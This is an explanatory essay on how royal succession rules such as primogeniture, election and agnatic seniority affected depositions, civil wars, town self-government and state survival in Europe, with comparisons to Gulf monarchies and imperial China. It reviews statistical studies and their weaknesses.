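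Medieval and early modern writers had good reasons to present a war as a quarrel over inheritance, because a claim to the throne made a rebel look like a wronged heir and gave an invader a legal excuse. Louis XIV invaded the Spanish Netherlands in 1667, less than two years after the death of Philip IV of Spain, claiming that part of the inheritance belonged to his wife. The claim was dubious, and Louis mainly wanted the territory. A historian who took his word would blame the succession for a war that Louis might have started anyway.

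Comparing dates is less vulnerable to this problem. To test whether civil wars follow natural deaths, one needs to know when the king died and when the fighting began, but not what a chronicler thought caused the war.

The recorded dates may be biased, however. A chronicler who organised his work by reigns might have described the troubles at the start of a new reign in detail and left out a similar revolt ten years later. He might also have dated the start of a long quarrel to the king's death because that was a natural place to begin the story. Both habits would make wars appear more concentrated around successions than they were. If chroniclers treated all kingdoms alike, this false increase should be about as large in hereditary monarchies as in elective ones, so chroniclers' habits alone are unlikely to explain the gap that Kokkonen and Sundell found between the two. They would be a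 more plausible explanation if record-keeping improved just as primogeniture spread.

Scholars also have to decide which conflicts are civil wars. The historian Cathal Nolan describes the 1689–1691 war in Ireland as a civil war for the Irish, a war of succession for England and an international war for most of the other participants. Start and end dates can be equally uncertain, as with the barons' revolt against King John, which continued after he died. These choices affect results even for recent wars, which have much better records. When political scientists recoded the civil wars of 1945 to 2016 using a stricter definition and reran several published studies, the original findings often weakened or disappeared.

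### What historians object to

In his 2023 review of *The Politics of Succession* (Kokkonen et al., 2022), the historian Jonathan Lyon objects mainly to the book's choice of states. The book uses data on more than 700 rulers in 27 states and on the dates and lengths of those states' internal and external wars. Lyon thinks the selection is strongly biased towards places that had become modern-looking states by 1800. His main example is the Holy Roman Empire, which the book stops treating as a functioning state after 1356, when an imperial decree called the Golden Bull fixed the rules for electing its ruler.

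Leaving out the later Empire probably makes elective monarchy look more dangerous than it was. The electors chose a Habsburg every time between 1438 and 1740, usually without a war over the crown. But the exclusion is also defensible, because the emperor had limited power over his princes and his crown may not have been worth a civil war.

A list of royal deaths also leaves out the princes below the emperor, whose deaths could cause equally disruptive succession crises. Henry Raspe, Landgrave of Thuringia in central Germany, died childless in 1247. No clear rule determined who should inherit his lands, and several claimants fought over them for 17 years, according to Doucette.

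Lyon also criticizes the coding of parliaments. The book shows many more meetings of "parliament-like institutions" in the eleventh century than in any later one, and he asks what the authors counted as a meeting. He doesn't raise this objection to their list of wars, but the same doubt applies there. A skirmish between two barons and a march on the capital both involve fighting, and whoever codes the wars has to draw a line between them for each century, using sources of very uneven quality.

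Lyon does not dispute the direction of the effect the book reports. He writes that historians already knew that the Carolingian kings caused upheaval by dividing their lands among their sons, and that a long run of father-to-son successions under the Capetian kings stabilised France. The book's numbers were meant to estimate how general this pattern was, which is why the choice of states matters so much. The number of relatives a king had also affected the risk. Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues (2021) found in *Blood Is Thicker than Water* that male relatives made civil wars less likely.

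### Towns that gained from a lord's death

Some people gained from a ruler's death without fighting for the throne. A few months after Duke Henry III of Brabant died in 1261, the cities in his duchy formed a league to press their interests. From then on, his successor asked for their consent to every important decision.

To test whether this happened regularly, Doucette followed 293 towns between the Netherlands and Switzerland from 1000 to 1400 and recorded the year each first had a council of citizens that helped govern it. Before then, a lord, a churchman or an appointed official governed the town. A town had a 0.7 percent chance of gaining self-government in an average year and a 1.9 percent chance in the year after its lord died naturally.

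The difference of 1.2 percentage points has a standard error of 0.5, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.2 points. Natural deaths were also rare, occurring in 2.8 percent of the years in the sample. If the central estimate is right, deaths in the previous year account for

$$\frac{0.028 \times 1.2}{0.7} \approx 0.05$$

or about one in twenty of the towns' transitions to self-government. Most towns won their councils at other times, just as most of the wars in the invented kingdom broke out in ordinary years.

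A town that tried to take power while its lord was secure ran a serious risk. When the cities of northern Italy rebelled against Emperor Frederick Barbarossa, he had Milan razed in 1162. A new lord was easier to bargain with because he needed supporters and couldn't be sure his predecessor's allies would stay loyal. A town could offer him its support in exchange for a council, or threaten to back somebody else.

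The threat worked only if the town could defend itself. Doucette found no effect of a lord's death in towns without walls, or in towns where the lord had a resident administrator. Wealth made little difference. Towns also seem to have needed a model to copy. The Cluniac and Dominican orders governed themselves, and a lord's death raised the chance of self-government by 1.8 percentage points in towns that had one of their monasteries. It had no effect in towns more than about 200 kilometres from one.

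Doucette's method of dating self-government may be flawed. He used the first mention of a council, which usually comes from a charter, and new lords issued charters when they took over. A council that had met informally for years might therefore appear in the records only after a succession. But new lords also issued charters to unwalled towns, and Doucette found no increase there. He also found none after the deaths of bishops who ruled towns, although that check covers only seven bishoprics. Bishops' successors depended mainly on the clergy, the emperor and neighbouring lords, so they needed the townspeople's support less.

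Doucette also checked whether towns had begun to gain self-government before the lord died, as they might if he had been ill for a long time or if enemies had secretly killed him. He found no increase in the two years before a death, a slight one in the year of the death and a larger one the year after. Towns that won their councils this way ended up with about as much autonomy as the others. He expects a weaker effect in modern dictatorships, where the army can easily retake a rebellious town and rulers seldom divide their territory among their children.

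## What primogeniture changed

A king's death could start a war, but he could also lose his throne while alive. Tullock expected primogeniture to protect living kings too, because a son can wait for the crown. Kokkonen and Sundell tested this in a 2014 study of 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800.

| | Primogeniture | Election | Agnatic seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
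| Deposed by domestic rivals | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Mean reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
| Depositions per 100 ruler-years | 0.7 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| Mean age on taking the throne | 26.0 | 30.4 | 35.3 |
| Mean age gap to successor | 22.3 years | 15.3 years | 9.6 years |
| Succeeded by a son | 56% | 25% | 22% |
| Succeeded by a brother | 10% | 10% | 24% |

The rates per 100 ruler-years come from dividing the share of kings deposed by the mean length of reign. Elected kings were three times as likely as kings under primogeniture to be deposed per reign, and more than five times as likely per year. The yearly gap is wider because kings under primogeniture reigned far longer, which gave their rivals more time to overthrow them.

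Kings under primogeniture reigned longer mostly because they were deposed less often, rather than because they started younger. Reigns ended in other ways, mostly through natural death, at similar rates under all three rules: about 3.9 per 100 ruler-years under primogeniture, 4.1 under election and 4.7 under seniority.

### What the survival model compares

The table mixes eras and regions. For instance, most kings under agnatic seniority ruled in eastern Europe before about 1300. To separate the effect of the succession rule from other influences, Kokkonen and Sundell used a Cox model, a common method for studying how long something lasts.

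Suppose that rivals overthrow a king in the ninth year of his reign. The researcher compares him with all the other kings who reached their ninth year and notes which succession rule each of them lived under. Repeating this for every deposition shows whether elected kings turn up among the overthrown more often than their numbers would predict. In symbols, the risk that king $i$ faces in year $t$ of his reign is

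$$h_i(t) = h_0(t) \times e^{\beta x_i}$$

where $h_0(t)$ is the risk for an elected king, and $x_i$ is 1 under primogeniture and 0 under election. The hazard ratio, $e^{\beta}$, is the number by which primogeniture multiplies the risk. Unlike the Weibull model, the Cox model does not assume any particular pattern in how $h_0$ rises or falls during a reign. It does assume that the ratio stays the same throughout.

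| Hazard ratio compared with election | Primogeniture | Agnatic seniority |
|---|---|---|
| All states, adjusted for time trends | 0.25 | 1.98 |
| All states, with further controls | 0.37 | 1.38 |
| Within states, adjusted for time trends | 0.31 | 2.19 |
| Within states, with further controls | 0.35 | 2.63 |

With further controls, a king under primogeniture faced 37 percent of an elected king's risk of deposition. These controls were whether the state had a parliament, its branch of Christianity, how often foreign enemies removed its other monarchs in the same century and, in the comparison of all states, how long the state had existed. If an elected king had a 4 percent chance of being deposed each year, his chance of losing the throne within 15 years would be 46 percent. For a king under primogeniture, it would be 20 percent.

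The within-state figures come from a stricter test, in which each state has its own baseline risk. It compares Danish kings under primogeniture only with elected Danish kings, so lasting differences between Denmark and other states can't affect the result. The true value of the 0.35 ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6. Morby's narrower list of depositions gives similar ratios for primogeniture, from 0.24 to 0.38, but much higher ones for seniority, from 3.6 to 11.7.

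### Which succession problem is worse

Kings under agnatic seniority, whose heirs were usually brothers, were overthrown more often than elected kings. Kings under seniority faced the crown-prince problem, while elected kings faced the coordination problem of disagreement among the nobles. Kokkonen and Sundell therefore conclude that the crown-prince problem is the worse of the two, and that a ruler is safer without a clear successor than with one of about his own age.

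This conclusion concerns only the ruler's safety, because a war that breaks out after a king dies naturally does not count as a deposition. The lack of an heir should do the most damage to the kingdom at that point. Seniority also seldom worked as designed, since brothers succeeded only 24 percent of the kings who lived under it. Nobles under seniority may have faced both ambitious brothers and uncertainty about the next king.

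The comparison of all states, with controls, doesn't show a clear difference between seniority and election. The comparison within states does show one, but only Hungary, Poland and Russia used both rules, and in all three seniority came first. In Hungary, for example, the kings under seniority ruled before 1205 and the elected kings after 1300. The model adjusts for a general time trend, but three kingdoms are a small sample for a general claim.

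Monarchs succeeded by a brother were four times as likely to be deposed as those succeeded by a son, or six times as likely with Morby's list. This seems to be more direct evidence for Tullock's argument, but a king's successor is known only after the reign ends, and a deposition can determine who it is. When Catherine the Great overthrew her husband, Peter III of Russia, in 1762, she took the throne herself although they had a seven-year-old son. A coder would record that Peter was not succeeded by his son, but this was a result of the coup. A king deposed at 22 has also had little time to raise a son who could succeed him.

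Kokkonen and Sundell acknowledge the problem, but reply that most sons and brothers who took the throne had probably been the intended heirs. They call the test the best available but not definitive, and their main estimate for primogeniture does not depend on it. When they add the successor's identity to the model, the ratio for primogeniture rises from 0.42 to 0.52, and with Morby's list it becomes too close to 1 to distinguish from no effect. We would expect this if patient sons explained part of the benefit, but also if coups determined who came next.

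A king's age when he took the throne is better evidence, because it is known in advance. Each additional year of age raised the risk of deposition by about 2 percent, perhaps because nobles expected an older king to have fewer years to reward them. But age and the king's relationship to his predecessor together account for little of the benefit of primogeniture.

### Did secure kings choose primogeniture?

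Nobles who elect a king can demand concessions from each new candidate, and they lose that right when the crown becomes hereditary. A king powerful enough to take it away may have been hard to depose even without primogeniture. Kokkonen and Sundell write that many monarchs pushed for primogeniture, which makes this more plausible.

Danish kings were safer after the crown became hereditary, but we can't tell whether the inheritance law or absolute power protected them, because Denmark adopted both within months. In 1660, Frederick III had just held Copenhagen against a Swedish siege. Its citizens supported him, and the nobles were unpopular. An assembly of the estates made the crown hereditary and released him from the charter of concessions he had signed at his election. Within months he was an absolute monarch. Rivals had deposed 42 percent of Denmark's elected kings, but none of the six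 who ruled under primogeniture before 1808.

The within-state comparison only partly answers the objection, because it removes permanent differences between strong and weak monarchies but not a growth in royal power just before the law changed. Kokkonen and Sundell therefore also control for whether domestic rivals had deposed the previous monarch, as a rough sign of a troubled period. The within-state ratio hardly changes, at 0.34. They call this a very tough test, since past depositions may themselves result from the succession rule, and controlling for them could hide part of its benefit. But the control can still miss a growth in royal power, since a king can become much stronger without his predecessor having been overthrown.

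Royal strength was not the only reason for adopting primogeniture. Kokkonen and Sundell attribute much of its adoption to the Catholic Church, which required kings to have only one wife at a time and so reduced the number of legitimate heirs. Some kings had only one son, so primogeniture followed automatically, whether or not the king was secure. But monogamy also prevented quarrels between wives over whose son should rule, so it may account for part of the model's estimated effect of primogeniture.

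Primogeniture might also have spread while Europe was becoming calmer for other reasons. To check this, Kokkonen and Sundell controlled for how widespread primogeniture was in each century, and their results held. But they also report Lisa Blaydes and Eric Chaney's finding that European reigns began to lengthen centuries before primogeniture became common in the twelfth century. Something else must have started that trend, though primogeniture could have extended it.

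### Twelve states that changed their rule

The within-state estimates depend on 12 states, because the other 30 kept the same succession rule throughout. The table gives the share of monarchs whom domestic rivals deposed, with the number of monarchs in brackets.

| State | Primogeniture | Election | Agnatic seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bohemia | 0% (10) | 35% (17) | – |
| Denmark | 0% (6) | 42% (36) | – |
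| England | 38% (26) | 56% (9) | – |
| France | 19% (26) | 0% (5) | – |
| Gwynedd (Wales) | 0% (4) | 70% (10) | – |
| Hungary | 13% (8) | 26% (19) | 47% (19) |
| Norway | 0% (8) | 47% (34) | – |
| Poland | 0% (2) | 28% (25) | 57% (30) |
| Russia | 25% (12) | 33% (9) | 50% (6) |
| Scotland | 22% (18) | 67% (9) | – |
| Sweden | 21% (14) | 55% (38) | – |
| United Provinces | 50% (2) | 0% (4) | – |

In 10 of the 12, kings were safer under primogeniture than under election. Overall, about 20 percent of monarchs under primogeniture lost their thrones to domestic rivals, compared with 42 percent of elected monarchs.

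The exceptions are weak evidence against primogeniture. The United Provinces had only six rulers in the data. France's five "elected" kings belonged to the Capetian dynasty, in which sons had long succeeded their fathers, although the law did not yet guarantee it. When Kokkonen and Sundell classify states by long-standing practice instead of by law, they reach essentially the same conclusions.

Even under primogeniture, rivals deposed 38 percent of England's monarchs, not far below the average for elective monarchies. A fixed rule couldn't help when nobles wanted to remove a particular king, or when two branches of a family each claimed seniority, as in the Wars of the Roses.

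The coding slightly favours primogeniture because it dates a new law from the start of the reign in which it was adopted. Frederick III is listed as a king under primogeniture from 1648, though he was an elected king for his first 12 years and had to keep the throne that long to change the law. Every state that switched during a reign adds one such king to the primogeniture group. Removing one from each of the 12 states would raise the share deposed under primogeniture only from about 20 to 22 percent, so this bias can't explain the gap.

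A more serious problem is that states did not abandon primogeniture at random. Bohemia, Hungary, Norway, Poland and Russia all gave it up at some point. The male line of Hungary's Árpád dynasty died out in 1301 and that of the Bohemian royal house in 1306, and rival claimants then fought over both thrones. In the data, the kings of those years count as elected, although the conflicts began when primogeniture failed to produce an heir.

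The evidence from the 12 states therefore makes it unlikely that geography, culture or any other lasting feature explains why kings under primogeniture were safer. But it can't separate the effect of the law from the effects of whatever else changed with it. Several of the states also had so few monarchs under one of the rules that a single coup would change the result.

### Parliaments as a rival explanation

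Blaydes and Chaney thought that parliaments protected kings. Nobles who share in government have privileges to lose if a rebellion fails, so they have less reason to start one. Parliaments spread during the same centuries as primogeniture, so a careless researcher could attribute the effects of one to the other.

Across all states, monarchs with a parliament faced about half the deposition risk of monarchs without one (Kokkonen and Sundell report a hazard ratio of 0.50). When each state is compared only with itself over time, the ratio is 1.02, so there is no sign that kings became safer when their kingdom acquired a parliament. Perhaps the kingdoms that developed parliaments were already more stable. Primogeniture reduces the risk in both comparisons.

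The results give good reason to doubt that parliaments explain the apparent benefit of primogeniture, but not to doubt that parliaments helped kings at all. A state counts as having a parliament for a whole century if one met at least once in that century, so an assembly that met for a week in 1295 would count as a parliament for a king who died in 1205. This crude measure makes a real effect harder to find. The estimate is also so uncertain that parliaments could have cut the risk by 40 percent or raised it by more than 70 percent.

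### Children and incompetents on the throne

Rousseau thought that people had accepted the risk of "children, monstrosities, or imbeciles as rulers" to avoid disputes over the choice of good kings. *Why Monarchy?*, a study of how hereditary rule rose and declined, notes that when rulers are chosen by merit, any number of people can claim to be the strongest or wisest candidate. Such claims are hard to settle without a fight, but everyone can see who the king's eldest son is, whatever his abilities.

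Charles II of Spain, whose death led to the War of the Spanish Succession, was both a child king and an incapable one. He inherited the throne in 1665, at about age four, and his mother ruled for him. In 1677 his illegitimate half-brother, Juan José, marched on Madrid with an army, took over the government and sent the queen mother away. Kokkonen and Sundell track only nominal rulers, not regents, so this seizure of power would not appear as a deposition. The 16 percent figure probably leaves out other fights among nobles for control of a king they had no need to remove.

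According to *History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer 2025), Charles II of Spain began to talk at four and walk at eight, and he never governed effectively. His parents were uncle and niece, and earlier generations of his family had also married relatives, so he was as inbred as the child of a brother and sister.

Ottinger and Voigtländer used inbreeding to measure how much a ruler's ability mattered. Historians tend to think well of a king whose country prospered, so comparing kings they rated able with kings they rated incapable would be misleading. Inbreeding avoids this bias because it reduced the ability of some heirs more or less at random. Royal families did not know it was harmful, and those heirs took the throne anyway. If states did worse under more inbred rulers, poor ability is the likely reason.

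The data cover more than 300 reigns in 13 states. Frederick Adams Woods, a biologist who graded royalty in the early twentieth century, judged 128 of 339 rulers clearly incapable, 123 clearly capable and 88 neither. One of the three measures of how the states fared also comes from Woods. The other two are changes in a state's territory and in its urban population.

Ottinger and Voigtländer found that more inbred rulers did worse on all three. One standard deviation higher ability, a typical difference between two rulers, led to a 16 percent gain in territory and a 14 percent gain in urban population over a reign. Woods believed that marriage within successful dynasties bred superior rulers, but that belief should have biased his grades in favor of inbred rulers, and new grades by Ottinger and Voigtländer gave similar results.

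Inbreeding could also be linked to poor state performance in some other way. If troubled dynasties arranged cousin marriages to secure alliances, for example, the trouble might explain both the inbred heir and the state's poor performance. Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore repeated the test using only the hidden part of each ruler's inbreeding, which came from marriages in earlier generations rather than from his parents' known relationship, and the findings held.

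The study shows that incompetent rulers harmed their states, and hereditary succession provided no way to reject them. It does not show that elected kings were more capable. Nobles who elected a king also usually chose from a royal family, and they may have preferred a weak candidate whom they could control. The damage depended on how much power the ruler had. Where parliaments or other institutions seriously limited him, his ability made almost no difference to territory or urban population. A parliament could therefore reduce the harm done by an incompetent heir under primogeniture, even if it did nothing to keep the king on his throne.

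Inexperienced kings may have done the most harm in war. In the eleventh and twelfth centuries, foreign enemies deposed monarchs more often in states with primogeniture than elsewhere, but after that they did so less often. Kokkonen and Sundell estimate that the disadvantage turned into an advantage after 200 to 300 years. They suggest that young or inept kings weakened these states at first, while internal peace gradually made the states stronger. This could explain why many nobles resisted primogeniture for so long.

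However, their model ties the change to the year a monarch took the throne, not to the age of the succession law. Primogeniture may simply have been riskier around 1050, when kings led their armies themselves, than around 1500, when they could rely more on professional commanders. Smith (2025) makes a similar argument about Asia in *Storm from the Steppes*, where father-to-son succession tended to disappear wherever cavalry warfare required a capable adult leader.

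### Which states lasted

By 1800, every state that had always used election or agnatic seniority had lost its independence, while more than half of those that had always used primogeniture survived.

| Succession rule | States | Survived | Lost through union | Conquered or broke up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture throughout | 19 | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Election or seniority throughout | 11 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
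| Changed over time | 12 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Of the five surviving states that changed their succession rule, four had practised primogeniture for centuries, and the fifth, Russia, adopted it in 1801. Poland tried to adopt it in 1791, as part of a constitution meant to strengthen the country, but its neighbours partitioned it before the law took effect.

The losses in the top row differ in kind from those in the second. Of the nine states with primogeniture that disappeared, Kokkonen and Sundell code only Mallorca as conquered. They code the other eight as ending in peaceful unions, most of them through inheritance. Inheriting a second kingdom is a success for a ruling family, though perhaps not for the nobles of the smaller kingdom. Some of these unions were less peaceful than the coding suggests. Naples, for example, passed to the Spanish crown in 1504 only after Spanish troops had driven out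 a French army.

The two groups differed in more than their succession rules. Most of the states that never adopted primogeniture were in south-eastern Europe, where they faced the Ottoman Empire, and the Mongols sacked Kiev in 1240. The Ottomans didn't practise primogeniture either, which makes it harder to argue that the states they conquered fell because they lacked it.

The table also exaggerates the contrast by how it counts the Holy Roman Empire. The empire appears as one elective state that broke up in 1356, while six of its territories (Austria, Bavaria, Brandenburg-Prussia, Hanover, the Palatinate and Saxony) count separately as states with primogeniture. Those six are among the ten survivors. Of the other 13 states with primogeniture, four survived. Kokkonen and Sundell call the evidence on survival tentative. It is much weaker than their evidence on depositions, which uses 961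 monarchs instead of 42 states.

### The remaining monarchies

Few monarchs still hold real power. *Why Monarchy?* lists 14 countries where they do, some of them tiny, such as Liechtenstein and Monaco. Kokkonen and Sundell examined 44 rulers of nine absolute monarchies, up to 2010, and counted a ruler as deposed if members of the elite removed or murdered him.

| Monarchy | Succession rule | Rulers | Deposed | Ruler-years |
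|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | Primogeniture | 4 | 0 | 87 |
| Brunei | Primogeniture | 4 | 0 | 104 |
| Morocco | Primogeniture | 3 | 0 | 53 |
| Jordan | Appointment | 4 | 1 | 64 |
| Abu Dhabi | Election | 7 | 4 | 101 |
| Kuwait | Election | 8 | 1 | 95 |
| Oman | Election | 3 | 1 | 97 |
| Qatar | Election | 5 | 2 | 100 |
| Saudi Arabia | Election | 6 | 2 | 78 |

"Election" here usually means that the royal family agrees on a successor, giving some weight to seniority. None of the 11 rulers under primogeniture was deposed, while 11 of the other 33 were, a rate of about 2 per 100 ruler-years. If the succession rule made no difference, there would be a 1 in 84 chance that the three monarchies without a deposition were exactly the three with primogeniture.

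That calculation treats the labels as certain, but two of them are debatable. Moroccan law and, since 1952, Jordanian law prescribe primogeniture but let the king choose a different heir, who can be a younger son in Morocco or a brother in Jordan. Kokkonen and Sundell classify Morocco as a primogeniture monarchy but not Jordan, because only Jordan's kings have used this option. This is reasonable, but Jordan's one deposed king, Talal, whom parliament removed in 1952 because of mental illness, was his father's eldest son. If Jordan were classified under primogeniture, the record of primogeniture would no longer be perfect.

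The depositions are not independent either. Three of Abu Dhabi's four were murders of ruling brothers between 1922 and 1928, and the first two killers each took the throne. Qaboos of Oman and Hamad of Qatar overthrew their fathers in 1970 and 1995. Both depositions count against election, but the sons were the young heirs whom Tullock expected to wait.

The sample also includes only monarchies that still existed in 2008, so it leaves out kings who lost their thrones when the monarchy was abolished. Iraq's Faisal II, for example, inherited the crown from his father at age three. Army officers overthrew and killed him in 1958, then declared a republic.

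## How the number of heirs affected stability

Primogeniture could settle a succession only if the king left a son to inherit. In Kokkonen and Sundell's 2014 data, sons succeeded just 56 percent of the monarchs who ruled under it. Some of the others had lost their thrones or had a grandson to succeed them, but many had no living son.

### How many sons a king needed

Suppose that each of a king's sons has a probability $s$ of outliving him, and that the death of one son makes the death of another no more likely. A king with $k$ sons then dies with none left with probability

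$$(1-s)^k$$

If $s = 0.5$, a king with one son has no heir half the time, while a king with three sons has none 12.5 percent of the time. Extra sons also make it more likely that several are alive when the throne falls vacant. The probability that exactly one survives is $ks(1-s)^{k-1}$, which gives these figures for $s = 0.5$:

| Sons | None survives | Exactly one survives | Two or more survive |
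|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 37.5% | 50% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 5.5% | 93.8% |

Deaths in a royal family were correlated because relatives shared palaces, infections and often inherited illnesses. Louis XIV of France lost three successive heirs in eleven months. Smallpox killed his son in April 1711, and measles killed his grandson and then his great-grandson early in 1712, leaving a two-year-old boy next in line.

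Shared dangers matter most for large families. Suppose the average son still has an even chance of outliving his father, but in one reign in ten an epidemic kills all the sons at once. The risk that a king with three sons is left without an heir then rises from 12.5 percent to 18 percent. For a king with seven sons, it rises from 0.8 percent to about 10 percent, and having more sons cannot bring it below the 10 percent risk of the epidemic.

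The formula gives the risk that no son survives, not the risk of a succession crisis. A king without sons may have a brother whom everyone accepts as heir, and a surviving son may be too young to rule.

### Marriage rules in Christian Europe

Most European kings had few sons who could inherit. The Church allowed them one wife at a time, made it very hard to replace her, and banned adoption and concubinage. Broadstreet's *The Rise of the Stationary Bandit* summarises the anthropologist Jack Goody's argument that the Church had a financial motive as well as a religious one, since families without heirs often left it their property.

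A king whose wife had no sons had few options. Henry VIII of England could not divorce Catherine of Aragon in the modern sense, so he tried to prove that their marriage had never been legal because she was his brother's widow.

Illegitimate sons could sometimes inherit in earlier centuries. William the Conqueror inherited Normandy in 1035 although his parents never married. By the seventeenth century, illegitimate sons were firmly excluded. Charles II of England had several sons by his mistresses but none by his wife, so the crown passed to his brother James in 1685. Charles's eldest illegitimate son, the Duke of Monmouth, claimed that his parents had secretly married, and he landed in Dorset with a small force. Few gentlemen joined him, and James had him beheaded within weeks. The rule left Charles without a son who could succeed him, but it also helped the elite agree on James.

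Kokkonen and Sundell describe the same trade-off for monogamy, which reduced quarrels among half-brothers but made dynasties more likely to die out. Under fully developed primogeniture, one can still identify an heir among distant relatives. The British royal family's website, for example, listed the first 24 people in line. Medieval courts found this much harder, partly because they often had no settled rule on whether women, or men descended through women, could inherit the throne.

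### The end of the House of Aviz

Portugal's royal dynasty, the House of Aviz, had plenty of boys but still died out in 1580. medieval.eu's *Lack of Medieval Male Heirs has Modern Impact* attributes this to a failure to produce male heirs after 1500, but King Manuel I left six sons when he died in 1521. Two became cardinals and so could not have legitimate children. A third never married, a fourth lost his children young, and a fifth left two daughters and a son who died unmarried.

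The line therefore depended on the eldest, John III. He and his wife had six sons, who all died before him. If each son had an independent, even chance of dying before his father, this would happen to one such family in 64. But John and his wife were first cousins, so the boys may have shared inherited weaknesses. Only one son, John Manuel, lived long enough to marry. He died at 16 in January 1554, and his widow gave birth to a son, Sebastian, eighteen days later.

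Sebastian became king of Portugal at three. He never married, and in August 1578 he died in battle in Morocco, aged 24. The crown went to his great-uncle Henry, a cardinal of 66 and the last legitimate man of the line. Henry asked the Pope to release him from his vows so that he could father an heir. Philip II of Spain, who wanted the throne, lobbied against the request, and the Pope did not grant it. Henry died in January 1580 without having named a successor.

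The three main claimants were all grandchildren of Manuel I, and each had a different defect.

| Claimant | Descent from Manuel I | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Philip II of Spain | Son of his daughter Isabella | A foreign king, descended through a woman |
| Catherine, Duchess of Braganza | Daughter of his son Duarte | A woman |
| António, Prior of Crato | Son of his son Luís | Illegitimate |

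A court that cared most about legitimate descent through men would have chosen Catherine, while one that insisted on a male ruler might have chosen Philip. António's supporters proclaimed him king, but Philip had the strongest army, which defeated António outside Lisbon in August 1580. The Portuguese estates accepted Philip the next year.

The dispute continued long after that. António held out in the Azores with French help, and several impostors claimed to be Sebastian. *A Family Affair in the Evolution of Absolutism* notes that pretenders were still contesting Habsburg rule in Portugal around 1611, during Russia's "Time of Troubles", which followed the end of Russia's own ruling house in 1598. In 1640 Portuguese nobles rebelled and made Catherine's grandson king. Spain did not recognise Portugal's independence until 1668.

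According to medieval.eu, historians generally associate the sixty years of absentee rule with the beginning of Portugal's decline. The union harmed Portugal, since Spain's Dutch enemies attacked Portuguese colonies too. But Sebastian's defeat had already destroyed much of the army and left Portugal with ransoms to pay, so the country might have been in trouble even if he had had three healthy brothers to succeed him.

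### What a shortage of heirs cost

Acharya and Lee (2019), in *Path Dependence in European Development*, tested whether a shortage of male heirs did lasting harm across Europe. They argue that medieval custom gave a king's close male relatives a fairly clear place in the succession but often left everyone else's claim uncertain. If a king had no close male relatives, distant cousins, women and foreign princes could all make plausible claims. The resulting wars destroyed courts, tax offices and other institutions, and families who expected such a war may have put less effort into building a state.

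Acharya and Lee contrast Paris with Naples, which was the richer city in the early Middle Ages. The Capetian kings ruled from Paris in an unbroken line from 987 to 1316 and laid the foundations of the French state. Naples suffered a series of civil wars over its throne. In one of them, Queen Joanna I, who had no surviving children, adopted a French prince as her heir. Her cousin Charles of Durazzo captured her, took the crown and had her killed in 1382.

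The Capetians' eleven consecutive father-to-son successions could have been luck. If every king from Hugh Capet onwards had fathered three sons, each with an independent 50 percent chance of surviving to succeed him, the family would have managed all eleven about 23 percent of the time. Europe had many dynasties, so we should expect a few to do as well.

Acharya and Lee compared European regions by how many male heirs their medieval rulers had. Regions whose rulers had many heirs had fewer internal wars and coups, and are richer today. They also had higher urban density in every century from 1300 to 1800, so the difference dates from well before industrialisation.

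Prosperity might instead have produced more heirs, because rich kings could feed and protect their children better. Acharya and Lee tested this explanation by looking at illegitimate sons, who would also have benefited from their father's wealth and health but usually could not succeed him. The number of illegitimate sons does not predict prosperity today, which makes it more likely that legitimate sons mattered because they could inherit. However, chroniclers recorded illegitimate children less carefully than princes, which weakens the test because patchy records can hide a real relationship.

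When several regions shared a king, the same chance in how many heirs he had affected them all. A dynasty that ruled ten regions is therefore closer to one independent observation than to ten, and a few unusually successful families could strongly influence the result. In *Elite Political Stability and Development*, a comment on an earlier draft, Opalo finds the argument about elite conflict and institutions convincing but thinks the link to incomes in 2007–2009 needs tighter justification. The evidence on wars and coups is more relevant to succession and requires fewer steps, since it does not depend on what happened in the following five centuries.

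### Brothers, sisters and daughters

A king's other relatives could also affect his safety. Kokkonen and colleagues studied 700 monarchs in 27 states between 1000 and 1799 and separated depositions by the monarch's family from depositions by outsiders, such as nobles. Male relatives mainly reduced the risks of deposition by outsiders and of civil war. Female relatives reduced the risk of deposition by both outsiders and family.

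We would expect this difference if a king's male relatives were both useful and dangerous to him. A brother could command an army or hold a province against rebels, but he could also claim the throne. A sister or daughter was less likely to have a claim that nobles would support. Her marriage could also give the king an ally and make war with her husband's family less likely, as Benzell and Cooke found in *A Network of Thrones*.

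Emperor Rudolf II never married, and his brother Matthias gradually took over his lands with the support of other Habsburg archdukes. In 1611 Rudolf lost Bohemia, his last kingdom. *A Family Affair in the Evolution of Absolutism* compares his fall to Shakespeare's *The Tempest*, in which Antonio takes the dukedom of Milan from his brother Prospero.

The effect of family size on stability is hard to study because a long reign gives a king more time to have children. If a researcher counted each king's children at the end of his reign, large families would seem to protect kings even if family size had no effect. The number of siblings is less affected by this problem, since most of a king's siblings are usually born before he takes the throne.

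An earlier version of the study by Kokkonen and colleagues found that the number of relatives a king had stopped mattering in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. This was probably because kings acquired larger professional armies and more officials, so they no longer needed relatives to hold castles for them.

### Emperors with many sons

Chinese emperors faced fewer restrictions on having heirs. An emperor could have only one empress at a time but many concubines, whose sons could inherit. Keith McMahon describes this as both a privilege and an obligation, because the ruler had a sacred duty to continue the line. Broadstreet reports that emperors between 221 BC and 1911 averaged 7.57 spouses, 6.97 sons and 3.12 daughters.

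If an emperor had the average seven sons, and each had an independent even chance of outliving him, he would die without an heir less than 1 percent of the time. The actual share of emperors with no sons was higher, though under 20 percent, because sons were unevenly distributed. If one emperor has 14 sons and the next has none, they average seven, but one has no heir. Several emperors of the later Han dynasty, for example, died as children, so concubines could not have given them heirs.

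Yuhua Wang (2018) compared more than 1,000 monarchs in China and Europe between 1000 and 1800. He found that Chinese rulers stayed in power longer, by about 12 years in the eighteenth century, and attributed this to marriage and inheritance norms that gave them more potential successors. The 12-year figure calls for caution because China had only four emperors in that century, and two of them, Kangxi and Qianlong, reigned for about sixty years each. Broadstreet makes the weaker claim that Chinese and European rulers were about equally secure, and that both were more secure than Islamic rulers, whose probability of deposition reached almost 60 percent in the eighteenth century.

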